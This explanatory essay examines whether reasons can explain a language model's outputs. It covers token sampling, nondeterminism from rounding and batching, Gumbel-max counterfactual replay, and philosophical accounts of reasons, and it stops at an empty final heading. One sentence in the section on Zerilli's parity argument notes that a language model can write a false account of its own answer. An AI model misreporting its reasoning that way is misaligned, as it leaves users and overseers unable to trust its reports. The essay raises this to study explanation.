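# Whether reasons can fully explain an AI system's outputs

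## How a language model produces an output, and what counts as a reason for it

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can get different answers. This complicates the ordinary demand that a system that refuses a request or rejects a job applicant should have reasons somebody can state.

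Suppose a user tells a language model that they have lost the key to a filing cabinet and asks how to open it. An engineer sends the same message to the same model 100 times with the same settings. In 70 of these runs (complete generations from a given prompt), the model explains how to open the lock, and in 30 it declines. The user happened to get one of the 30 refusals. Why did the model refuse this time?

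The case is fictional, but real models do vary in this way. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards. Larsen ran each request five times at each of several randomness settings and used another model to label every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At the setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the label changed across the five runs for 13% to 24% of the requests, depending on the model. Some of that is noise, since the label still changed for 5% to 12% of requests with the random pick switched off, partly because the labelling model was inconsistent. But five runs also miss some unstable requests, since a request that truly splits 70/30 gives five identical results about 17% of the time. Responses to requests for copyrighted text varied most.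 One such request, run 20 times in total across all settings, got 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones.

### Tokens, scores and the draw

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands, according to Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*. Given the text so far, which includes the user's message, any instructions from the operator and whatever the model has already written, the network computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers call these scores logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

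$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1, giving the next-token distribution. Token $i$ is $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$ times as probable as token $j$, so adding the same amount to every score does not change the distribution.

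Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, dividing by $T$ first doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, which raises A's probability to about 0.87.

| Temperature | A (score 2) | B (score 1) | C (score 0) |
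| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more than 1.)

At any temperature above zero, every token keeps some probability, so operators usually cut off the unlikely tail as well. The common method is top-p sampling. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the others and rescales the rest to sum to 1. With $p = 0.9$ and temperature 1, tokens A and B together reach 0.91, so C drops out, and the probabilities of A and B become 0.73 and 0.27. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes how the set grows when the distribution is flat and shrinks when it is peaked. It also notes that people usually choose a temperature by ad hoc experimentation for their application.

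Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, leaving nothing to chance. It is also called temperature zero, because the distribution concentrates on the top token as $T$ approaches zero. In practice, commercial services give varying answers even at that setting, as *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains. Greedy text tends to be flat and to fall into loops, which is one argument for sampling. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives another. If a continuation is right in 45% of contexts of a certain kind, a system matches that proportion by writing it 45% of the time rather than always.

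Aboulalaâ also separates two operations that most descriptions treat as one. The network produces the whole distribution, and a further step selects a token from it. Suppose a line of length 1 is divided into pieces, each as long as the probability of its token. A random number between 0 and 1 then selects the token whose piece it falls in. In the example at temperature 1, A covers the line from 0 to 0.67, B from there to 0.91, and C the rest, so 0.42 selects A and 0.70 selects B. The lengths of the pieces already reflect everything the network has learned and everything in the user's request, while the random number is, in Aboulalaâ's words, "a plain uniform variable carrying no information about language".

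So if B comes up, the scores explain why B had a 24% chance, and the number 0.70 explains why B came up on this occasion. The request did not affect that number.

### From one draw to a refusal

After each draw the software appends the chosen token to the text, and the network computes a fresh distribution for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

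$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The 30% chance of refusal in the filing-cabinet case is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that amount to a refusal, and it need not appear anywhere in the network as a number. There are too many of these sequences to list, so the engineer has to estimate the chance by running the model many times. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 continuations of only 20 tokens.

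A simple invented example shows how the outcome develops as the model generates its answer. The answer opens with either "You" or "I", each with probability 0.5. An answer that opens with "You" goes on to give instructions 98% of the time. One that opens with "I" can continue "I can help" or "I can't help", and it gives instructions only 42% of the time. Overall, the model grants the request with probability 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.70. The chance of refusal is therefore 30% before the first word is drawn. Drawing "You" lowers it to 2% and drawing "I" raises it to 58%, although the two words mean almost nothing by themselves. After "I can't", refusal is close to certain.

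Most draws presumably change only the wording. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) shares that expectation but hypothesizes that at some individual tokens, swapping in a probable alternative substantially changes the outcome of all the text that follows. The paper suggests that if such forks occur at unexpected words, models may not be planning their final responses before they write, and the outcome may instead be determined as each token is sampled.

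Differences between outputs matter more when software turns the model's text into actions. Hydari and Iqbal's running example is a customer-support agent that can call tools as well as write. Given the same refund complaint, the agent may produce a command to look up the order in one run and a command to pass the case to a human in another. The two commands differ by a few tokens. The software then adds the tool's reply to the text that the model continues from, so the two runs proceed with different information.

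Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is working text that comes before the final answer. The software samples this text token by token like any other, so there are more draws before the answer and more places where runs can diverge. The final answer tends to follow from the chain of thought, which may focus in one run on the possibility that the cabinet belongs to an employer and in another on how often people lose keys. Hydari and Iqbal warn against reading such variety as a sign that the network searched through random lines of thought. In a standard design, the network applies the same layers in the same order each time, and the variety can come from sampling alone. A chain of thought about employers may well make a refusal almost certain, but sampling is part of the reason the run produced that chain of thought.

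### Reasons and causes

The word "reason" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) begins with normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on them. One normative reason to refuse is that the cabinet may belong to somebody else. Two normative reasons to help are that people often lose keys and that the information is easy to find. All three can hold at once in each of the 100 runs, and an observer can't tell from them what produced a particular answer.

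A motivating reason is a consideration that an agent acted on. The encyclopedia's example is a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. If she is corrupt, her motivating reason may be that the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The case for the tax is still as good, but the explanation of why she introduced it is different. Motivating reasons can also be false. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is that she has been unfaithful, which is false. The fact that he believes it explains the killing.

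Some behaviour, such as sneezing or tripping, has causes but no motivating reason. The philosopher Warren Quinn describes a less obvious case, in which someone turns on a radio out of a brute disposition to do so and sees nothing good about turning it on. The disposition explains the behaviour, but the person does not seem to be acting for a reason. This case complicates attempts to explain a model's outputs by reasons, because a high score for a token could be the same kind of disposition.

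Psychologists have looked at which of these explanations people actually give. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what the social sciences know about explanation, reports a scheme by the psychologist Bertram Malle that turns on whether people regard a behaviour as intentional. For unintentional behaviour they cite mere causes. For intentional behaviour they often give a reason explanation, which cites the beliefs, desires or values in the light of which the person acted and assumes that these made the action sensible from that person's point of view. But they may also point to what lay behind the reasons, such as upbringing, culture, personality or unconscious motives. Malle calls this a causal history of reasons. It does not require that the agent was aware of the factor or was being rational, and Miller notes that such explanations can make an agent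 look less rational and less in control. (Malle has one further category, enabling factors, for how an action succeeded once someone intended it.)

A customer asks a clerk in a hardware shop how to open a cabinet, and she refuses to explain. "She thought the cabinet might not be the customer's" is a reason explanation. "The owner trains the staff to be suspicious" gives the causal history of her reason. If she had instead failed to explain because a passing lorry made her mishear the question, the lorry would be a mere cause.

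The same distinctions apply to the model. "The cabinet might belong to someone else" would be a reason explanation of the refusal, provided that a language model can act for reasons at all, which many philosophers doubt. "The company trained it to be careful about break-ins" belongs to the causal history. The random number that selected "I" over "You" is a mere cause, and an odd one, because it is unrelated to the request, the training, or any consideration for or against helping. All three explanations could be true of the same refusal. A user who asks for the model's reasons and is told about its training has received a correct explanation, though of a different kind from the one they wanted.

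Interpretability researchers also look for the causes inside the network itself. They study the numbers it computes between prompt and output, and try to identify what its internal components represent and which of them produce a given behaviour. They test such a claim by altering a component and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

### Three things to explain

"Why did the model refuse?" can be a question about a single event, the refusal that this user received. Miller finds that people who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why it happened rather than something else. Here, the question is why the model refused rather than giving instructions. The 70 runs that gave instructions had the same prompt, network and settings as the 30 that refused, and no factor equally present in all 100 can explain the difference.

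The question can also be about the distribution that the refusal came from, which for this prompt on this model was 70% granting the request and 30% refusing. This split depends partly on the content of the request. If the user had added that the cabinet was their own, the share of refusals might have fallen to 5%; if they had mentioned a colleague's office, it might have risen to 80%. But the split also depends on sampling settings that are unrelated to the request. If a single draw between two tokens at temperature 1 decided whether the model granted the request, then with the same scores, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would change the split to about 84/16, raising it to 2 would change it to about 60/40, and greedy decoding would grant the request every time. So the 30% doesn't measure how strong the case for refusing was.

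The question may instead concern the model's general pattern of behaviour, such as why it responds more cautiously to questions about locks than to questions about hinges, and more cautiously still when nothing in the message indicates who owns the lock. Training and company policy are natural explanations for this pattern. They also help to explain why the filing-cabinet prompt leads to 30 refusals in 100 runs rather than 2, but they don't explain why the model refused on the 12th run and not on the 13th.

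The question about the single output is whether any reason can explain the refusal when the same conditions produced the opposite answer more than twice as often. The question about the distribution is how much of the 70/30 split comes from considerations that bear on the request, and how much comes from unrelated settings and quirks of the network. The question about the general pattern is whether the model's behaviour across many requests follows considerations that someone could state, and how much of that behaviour those considerations leave unexplained.

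## Where the variation comes from, and whether it can be removed or recorded

The 100 runs of the filing-cabinet request gave different answers because the software draws tokens at random. The arithmetic inside the network can also differ slightly from one request to the next, a server can have a fault, and the training that produced the network included random steps. An engineer can remove some of this variation and record some of it, and doing so changes which questions about a refusal can be answered.

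### The draw

A fixed procedure usually generates the random numbers behind the draw. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, points out that almost all computers are deterministic machines, so the software has to use a pseudo-random number generator. The generator turns a starting value, the seed, into a stream of numbers that look random. The seed may come from something as incidental as the time the program ran.

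The same seed always produces the same stream of random numbers. If the engineer had used one seed for all 100 runs, and nothing else had varied, all 100 answers would have been identical. The seed would determine whether they were all refusals or all sets of instructions, and about 30% of seeds would give refusals. The result would therefore still depend on chance, but only through the choice of seed. Greedy decoding removes the random draw.

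### Rounding and server load

Services can give different answers to the same prompt even under greedy decoding. Thinking Machines traced this variation to rounding combined with the number of other requests on the server at that moment.

Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. With three digits, 1230 is 1.23 × 10³ and 23.4 is 2.34 × 10¹. Their exact sum, 1253.4, needs five digits, so the computer stores 1250. Because each addition can lose digits, the order of the additions can affect the total. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

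A token's score is computed from many long sums, and its last digits can change if the numbers are added in a different order. But the operations that generate text typically add their numbers in a fixed order, and the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), gave results identical to the last bit. Thinking Machines therefore argues that a common explanation for the variation, that a GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models.

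But that order is fixed only for a given batch size. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together as a batch. A large batch has enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core can do whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and combine the results. Suppose cores that round to three significant digits have to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If one core adds them one at a time, the total is 1000, because 1004 rounds back to 1000 each time. If one core adds 1000 and 4 while another adds 4 and 4, the partial sums are 1000 and 8, and the total rounds to 1010.

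If the two most probable tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference of this kind can swap their order. The network then continues from a different text, and the answers can diverge. The number of other users who send messages at the same moment can thus affect the answer, but the content of their messages has no effect, so no information passes between users.

Thinking Machines measured how often this happens with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The company sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The 992 must have split further at later tokens.

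The remedy was to rewrite the relevant kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after one component was improved. Identical results are guaranteed only for a particular combination of hardware and software, and another type of GPU may add the numbers in a different order.

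Rounding has larger effects on models that write a long chain of thought. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, tested reasoning models while changing only the number and type of GPUs and the batch size. With greedy decoding, the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied by up to 9%, and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens, because small rounding differences in early tokens led to different chains of thought.

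The model in that test used a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which can represent only multiples of one eighth between 16 and 32. Exact scores of 20.01 and 20.05 would therefore both become 20. The paper proposes storing the network's weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32. The extra digits should make it rarer for rounding to decide between tokens, though they can't rule it out.

### Faults and training

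Large services run copies of the same model on many machines, and a bug may affect only some of them. Suppose a bug in the top-p step sometimes discards the most probable token on one group of servers. A user whose message reaches those servers may get a refusal that the network's scores made very unlikely, then get help by sending the same message again a minute later. The bug is a mere cause, like the lorry that made the shop clerk mishear the question, so no consideration explains the refusal. Engineers can remove a bug once they know about it, but one that affects few requests is easy to mistake for ordinary sampling variation, because both occasionally produce odd answers.

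Training adds randomness of a different kind. The network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its scores, typically start at random values, and the software shuffles the training examples. A second training run on the same data with another seed would end with different weights. One network might grant the filing-cabinet request 70 times in 100 and the other 55 times. If several networks that differ only in their training seed all refuse about 30% of the time, the data and the company's training methods probably account for the 70/30 split. If their refusal rates range from 10% to 60%, much of the split is an accident of training. This comparison requires several complete training runs, which are expensive for a large model.

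### What determinism leaves unexplained

If the company that runs the filing-cabinet model switches to greedy decoding, installs batch-invariant kernels and fixes its bugs, the same message will always get the same answer. This repeatability doesn't give the model a definite reason for its answer.

In the earlier example, the answer was equally likely to open with "You" or "I". Suppose the exact scores of the two tokens are also equal, and rounding puts "I" ahead in the last digit. Greedy decoding then picks "I" every time, followed by "can't", which is more probable than "can" at that point, so all 100 runs end in refusal. On a GPU that adds in a different order, "You" might come out ahead, and all 100 runs would give instructions. The considerations for and against helping are the same on both machines, and the probabilities the network computes are the same to within rounding. An engineer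 who saw 100 refusals might conclude that training had given the model a strong tendency to refuse such requests, even though the first token was a tie.

With determinism, identical requests get the same answer, so nobody has to explain why their answers differed. The user can still ask why the model refused rather than helped, and in this case it refused because of the order in which a chip added some numbers.

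The probabilities of the top candidates are not so close for most tokens. In the Feynman experiment, rounding made no difference to the first 102 tokens. When one token leads by a wide margin, that lead may well depend on the content of the request, in which case a reason might explain it. But the margin is the same whether or not the software is deterministic, and it can also be examined under ordinary sampling by looking at the probabilities.

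### Recording the draw

Instead of removing the draw, the engineer can keep a record of it. One option is to store the single random number that selected each token, such as the 0.70 that selected B in the earlier example. Another is the Gumbel-max method, which gives every token in the vocabulary its own random number. The software adds this noise to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

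$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

Each $u_i$ is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1, and the two logarithms turn it into a draw from the Gumbel distribution. About 90% of these draws lie between −1.1 and 3.0.

This particular noise gives every token exactly its softmax probability. At temperature 1, the chance that token $j$'s total is below some value $x$ is $\exp(-e^{z_j - x})$. Token $i$ wins with total $x$ if its own total is $x$ and all the others are lower. Multiplying these chances together and adding up over all values of $x$ gives

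$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{z_i - x} \exp\!\left(-e^{-x}\sum_j e^{z_j}\right) dx = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

which is the softmax formula. A user could not tell from the outputs that the software works this way.

The advantage is that the record shows which token the same noise would have selected if the scores had been different. For example, tokens A, B and C might have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and noise values of 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3.

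| Token | Score | Noise | Total | Total if A's score were 2.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The sampler selects B, although A was more probable. If a change in the prompt had raised A's score above 2.4, the sampler would have selected A with the same noise.

Running the model again on the changed prompt doesn't settle whether the change would have made a difference on this occasion, even though A comes up about 78% of the time with scores of 2.6, 1 and 0. If the noise is lost and the engineer knows only that B came up, the method still gives a probability that the change would have led to A. About 35% of the noise values that select B with the original scores select A with the new ones.

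Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) explain the distinction in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* using a three-level hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level covers correlations in observed data. The next covers interventions, where someone changes part of a system and sees what it does afterwards. The highest covers counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. A fresh run on a changed prompt is an intervention, while a replay with the old noise is a counterfactual, provided the noise describes how the software really made its selection.

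Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, introduced this use of the method for medical decisions. They wanted to know whether a patient who died under a doctor's care would have lived under a computer-generated treatment policy. They tested the method on a simple simulator of sepsis with four vital signs and three treatments. They built a statistical model of how patients respond to treatment from 1,000 simulated patient histories, deliberately leaving out blood glucose and diabetes, and derived a new policy from that model. The new policy scored higher than the original under standard evaluation methods, although it was actually worse.

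Oberst and Sontag then inferred noise values consistent with each patient's history and replayed them under the new policy. In 10% of the histories, the patient had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. One of these counterfactuals was false but useful for finding a flaw. The new policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the model, which had no glucose data, predicted a quick discharge.

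Language models are an easier case in one respect. Oberst and Sontag had to estimate how patients respond, but an engineer with access to the network can compute its scores for any changed prompt, at least up to rounding.

### Replaying the noise in language models

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a sampler that can replay its own draws. At each step they store the state of the random number generator, which is only a few numbers, and use it to regenerate the noise when they need it. This takes much less memory than storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every step. Reusing the original seed would not be enough, because the replay starts partway through an answer and the seed would reproduce the noise from the beginning.

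Researchers asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, for a short story about a captain. In the original story, Captain Lyra finds a legendary island, the treasure fades at her touch, and she realizes she has sacrificed everyone she loved. The researchers then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new random noise in the sampling, the story diverged after a few words. When they reused the original noise, the story followed the original almost word for word until the captain sighted the island, but it ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words of the story.

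Because the noise was the same in both versions, chance can't explain why the endings differ. The name changed the scores, which led to a happy ending. This is a fairly precise causal explanation, but it doesn't provide a reason, because being called Maeve doesn't count in favour of getting one's lover back.

The pattern held on a larger scale. Chatzi and colleagues took answers to 2,000 user questions, replaced one token in each at two different places, and regenerated the rest. Replaying the noise gave text closer to the original than fresh noise did, for both Llama and a second model, Ministral-8B-Instruct.

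They also used the method to look for bias. Llama generated census records for fictional people, listing age, sex, race, occupation, income and other details in a fixed order. The researchers changed each person's sex and regenerated the details that followed, using the same noise. Income stayed the same or fell for most of the men, and stayed the same or rose for most of the women. The median incomes of men and women in the original records were identical, so comparing medians would have missed this. The sample was small, with only 114 people. But the same test could in principle be run on a system that screens job applicants. It would address a question a rejected applicant might ask, which is whether the result would have been different for a man.

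All this requires a record of the generator's state, which most services don't give their users. Ravfogel and colleagues instead start from a finished text and work backwards to noise that could have produced it. At each position they draw a total for the token that appears in the text, then draw totals for all the other tokens on the condition that these are lower. Subtracting the network's scores from the totals gives one possible set of noise values. Many other sets would have produced the same text, so a single reconstruction shows only what might have happened, and the engineer must repeat it to get a probability.

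They used this to test edits to the network itself. One technique, MEMIT, changes a small part of the weights to replace a single fact. They used it to make GPT2-XL, an older model, place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They then generated 500 continuations of Wikipedia sentences with the original network, recovered noise for each and replayed it through the edited network. A perfectly targeted edit should have left nearly all of these continuations unchanged, but the replayed text differed from the original by about 10% to 15%, measured by the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. MEMIT was the most precise of the techniques they tested.

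They also replayed 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. Of the edited network's versions, 54.6% named Rome and the rest still named Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. With fresh noise, they could not have told whether the edit or the new noise caused those changes.

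Later work has found other uses for shared noise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compares different models by giving them the same source of randomness. On standard benchmarks, this method reached the same conclusions as ordinary sampling with up to 75% fewer samples. But when another model judged pairs of answers, the two methods gave different win rates, and the paper suggests that some apparent advantages of one model over another may be artefacts of the randomness. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers noise from existing student writing and uses it to generate alternative versions, with an adjustable setting for how strongly the recovered noise keeps the new text close to the original.

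That pull can also be a drawback. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) observes that a token-level replay always raises the probability of the token that originally appeared. The noise is tied to a token at a position, regardless of meaning. If a changed prompt adds one word near the start of the answer, the noise that favoured "can't" at the second position still favours it there, even if the sentence now needs it at the third.

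### How the answer depends on the sampler

Each token has the same probability under the Gumbel-max method as under the one-number method, so no amount of output can show which one a service uses. But the two methods can give different results for what would have happened if the prompt had been different. Suppose token B was sampled, and changing the prompt would have changed the probabilities as follows.

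| Token | Old probability | New probability | New ÷ old | Old range on the line | New range on the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.665 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0 to 0.665 | 0 to 0.22 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.58 | 2.37 | 0.665 to 0.91 | 0.22 to 0.80 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.20 | 2.22 | 0.91 to 1 | 0.80 to 1 |

Gumbel-max is certain to select B again. If the noise stays fixed, another token can overtake B only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than B's, and none has. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability. The one-number method can switch from B to C even though B has become more than twice as probable. For example, 0.85 fell in B's range before the change and falls in C's range afterwards. The same happens for about 45% of the numbers that originally selected B.

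The one-number method also depends on the arbitrary order of the tokens along the line. If B came first, its range would grow from 0–0.245 to 0–0.58, and every number that gave B before would still give B. Oberst and Sontag give a similar example with four outcomes, in which swapping the last two changes the counterfactual result. They find such results unintuitive, and this is their main argument for requiring stability.

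Ravfogel and colleagues offer a further argument for Gumbel noise, based on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice. In that model, each option has a fixed appeal plus a random fluctuation, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If a sampler works this way with independent noise, and has to reproduce the softmax probabilities for more than two options, the noise must follow the Gumbel distribution. Ravfogel and colleagues admit that they base the starting assumption on precedent. A model of how people choose is not evidence about what a company's software does, and other samplers also satisfy stability. In practice, the choice of sampler affects the size of the result more than its direction. When Chatzi and colleagues repeated their comparison with the one-number method, the replayed text was still closer to the original than text with fresh noise,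 but less close than with Gumbel-max. They also note that common cut-offs such as top-p can break the guarantee of stability.

Beckers argues that a counterfactual about a language model should not depend on any of this. On his view, the intended meaning of a language model is its probability distribution, and the sampler is an implementation detail. To find out what the model might have answered to a different prompt, one should run it on that prompt, several times if necessary. Its answer to the original prompt is irrelevant. This works for any commercial service, without access to its software. Beckers adds that stability is the wrong property for explanation in particular, because to explain an output counterfactually, one looks for a small change in the input that would have led to a very different output. A method that favours the original output makes such changes harder to find.

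Beckers is right that the data do not favour one sampler over another, but his proposal leaves unanswered what would have happened on the particular occasion. If the company recorded its noise, there is a fact about what its software would have produced with the same noise and a different message, and the user may care about that fact. Rerunning the software to find out also requires repeatable arithmetic, since a rounding difference could reverse the order of two nearly equal totals. Whether citing the noise would complete an explanation of the refusal is a separate question.

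Even without a record, some answers hold however the software selects its tokens. Suppose the system refused a user's filing-cabinet request, which had a 30% chance of refusal, and that saying the cabinet was their own would have lowered that chance to 5%. At most 5% of all draws can then lead to a refusal under both messages, which is one sixth of the 30% that lead to a refusal under the original. The chance that the system would still have refused this user if they had said the cabinet was theirs is therefore at most 17%. The table applies the same calculation to two other changes.

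| Change to the message | Chance of refusal in a fresh run | Lowest chance for this user under any sampler | Highest chance for this user under any sampler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cabinet is the user's own | 5% | 0% | 17% |
| A rewording that leaves the overall chance alone | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| The cabinet is in a colleague's office | 80% | 33% | 100% |

Beckers uses a two-outcome example to show that the answer can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, as it does here for the rewording. The range is narrow for the user's own cabinet, because ownership has a large effect on the distribution. So this user would probably have got help if they had said the cabinet was theirs, whichever sampler the company runs. Showing that a slightly politer message would have made the difference requires the recorded noise.

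## Whether an AI system has reasons at all

A record of the random draw can show that the model would have helped if the user had said they owned the cabinet, but this doesn't establish that doubt about ownership was the model's reason for refusing. If a language model cannot act for reasons, no motivating reason explains any of its outputs, whether or not the software draws tokens at random.

Philosophers have mostly debated whether AI systems have reasons by considering classifiers, simpler systems that take facts about a case and return a label or a score, such as "high risk" for a prisoner who is up for parole. The dispute is about explainable AI, a family of methods that produce readable explanations of systems too complicated to follow. One of the best known, LIME, explains a single decision by making many slightly altered copies of the case, recording what the classifier does with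 each, and fitting a simple formula to the results. LIME's inventors tried it on a network that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They found that the network relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs in its training data had snow in them. This finding doesn't settle whether the network believed that snow was a sign of a wolf.

### Beliefs and goals as a working description

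Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, holds that reports of this kind are often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, even though they may leave out most of what the network computed and idealize the rest. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone could in principle predict a chess program's next move from the flow of electrons in the computer or from the program's code, but it is far easier to assume that the program knows the rules, wants to win and will choose one of the better moves. For Dennett, if this works well enough, there is no further question of whether the program really has those beliefs.

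Zerilli applies the idea to a network that scores prisoners using 80 facts about each of them. Those facts serve as beliefs about the case, and the generalizations the network learned in training serve as background beliefs. Suppose one of these is that a prisoner is high-risk if the offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale and the prisoner is over 21. If the others are just as simple, anyone can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence rated 7 will be scored low-risk. The rules are invented, but Zerilli cites a real risk tool that used 137 variables but whose scores could be predicted from a person's age and number of previous convictions. He concedes that the goals in such cases are rather trivial, since the network's only goal is to assign a score.

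On this account, an explanation has to be short enough to understand. If a town council bans tall buildings, residents learn more from the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority than from brain scans of the members. An explanation also has to predict behaviour, because the factors it cites were at work only if one could use them to reliably predict the same outcome in a replay of events.

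Zerilli also argues that AI systems and people should be held to the same standard of explanation. We accept short explanations in terms of beliefs and goals from judges and officials, although nobody can follow what happens in their brains. A network that does an official's job is about as hard to follow as a brain, so the same kind of explanation should be enough unless something special about the case calls for more. One case that does is a system that learned pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively. A doctor who knew only that the system "believed" this couldn't tell whether to trust its recommendations.

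The parity argument relies on a weak premise, that human and machine decisions are equally opaque. Peters, in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, denies this because the reasons people give help to regulate what they do. A shop clerk who says she never explains locks to people who can't show they own the cabinet has more or less announced a rule, and she will feel some pressure to apply it to the next customer. A LIME explanation puts no such pressure on a classifier. Zerilli also assumes that these systems are too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives. That assumption is fairly safe for a parole classifier but much less safe for a language model, which can write a false account of its own answer.

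### What the person in charge needs to know

Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith (2022) approach reasons differently, by asking who is to blame when an automated decision wrongs someone. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, uses a hiring system that ranks applicants. Because the system is biased against Black women, it ranks April, a Black woman, too low for the short list, and Herbert rejects her. He knows he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. An independent body has accredited the system, so he isn't at fault for trusting it. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not morally responsible for the discrimination, and that quite possibly nobody is.

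If Herbert learned from an explanation that the system had relied on April's college, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the college is a historically Black one and start checking how the system rates similar candidates.

Herbert most needs the system's reasons when he and the system disagree. Suppose he had put April in his top three for her work experience, her grades at Yale and a foreign language, but the system had not. The system may be biased, or it may have picked up a pattern that Herbert missed, such as that people with these strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without the system's reasons, he can't tell which, and whatever he decides is arbitrary. If he and the system always agreed, there would be little point in having both.

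Baum and colleagues think Herbert needs reasons in particular, and they extend the example to show why. April got into Yale because her mother bribed the school, a fact available to both Herbert and the system. The system might report that it would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. That is true but ambiguous, because the bribe may cancel the credit that a Yale degree would normally earn, count against April as a sign of poor character, or both. Herbert, who is not very scrupulous himself, agrees that the bribe cancels the credit but sees a rich and well-connected family as an asset to the company. To settle the disagreement, he has to know what role each fact played and how much weight it had.

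Baum and colleagues loosen the definition of a reason so that a hiring system could have one. On their functional account, a motivating reason is a piece of information, true or false, that plays a certain role in determining the output, even if the system is not aware of it. They accept that a network may contain nothing like a process of reasoning, or one too alien for people to grasp. In that case they would build a simpler system that gives nearly the same recommendations for similar applicants, as LIME does, but design it so that one can properly attribute reasons to it.

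### What moved the system

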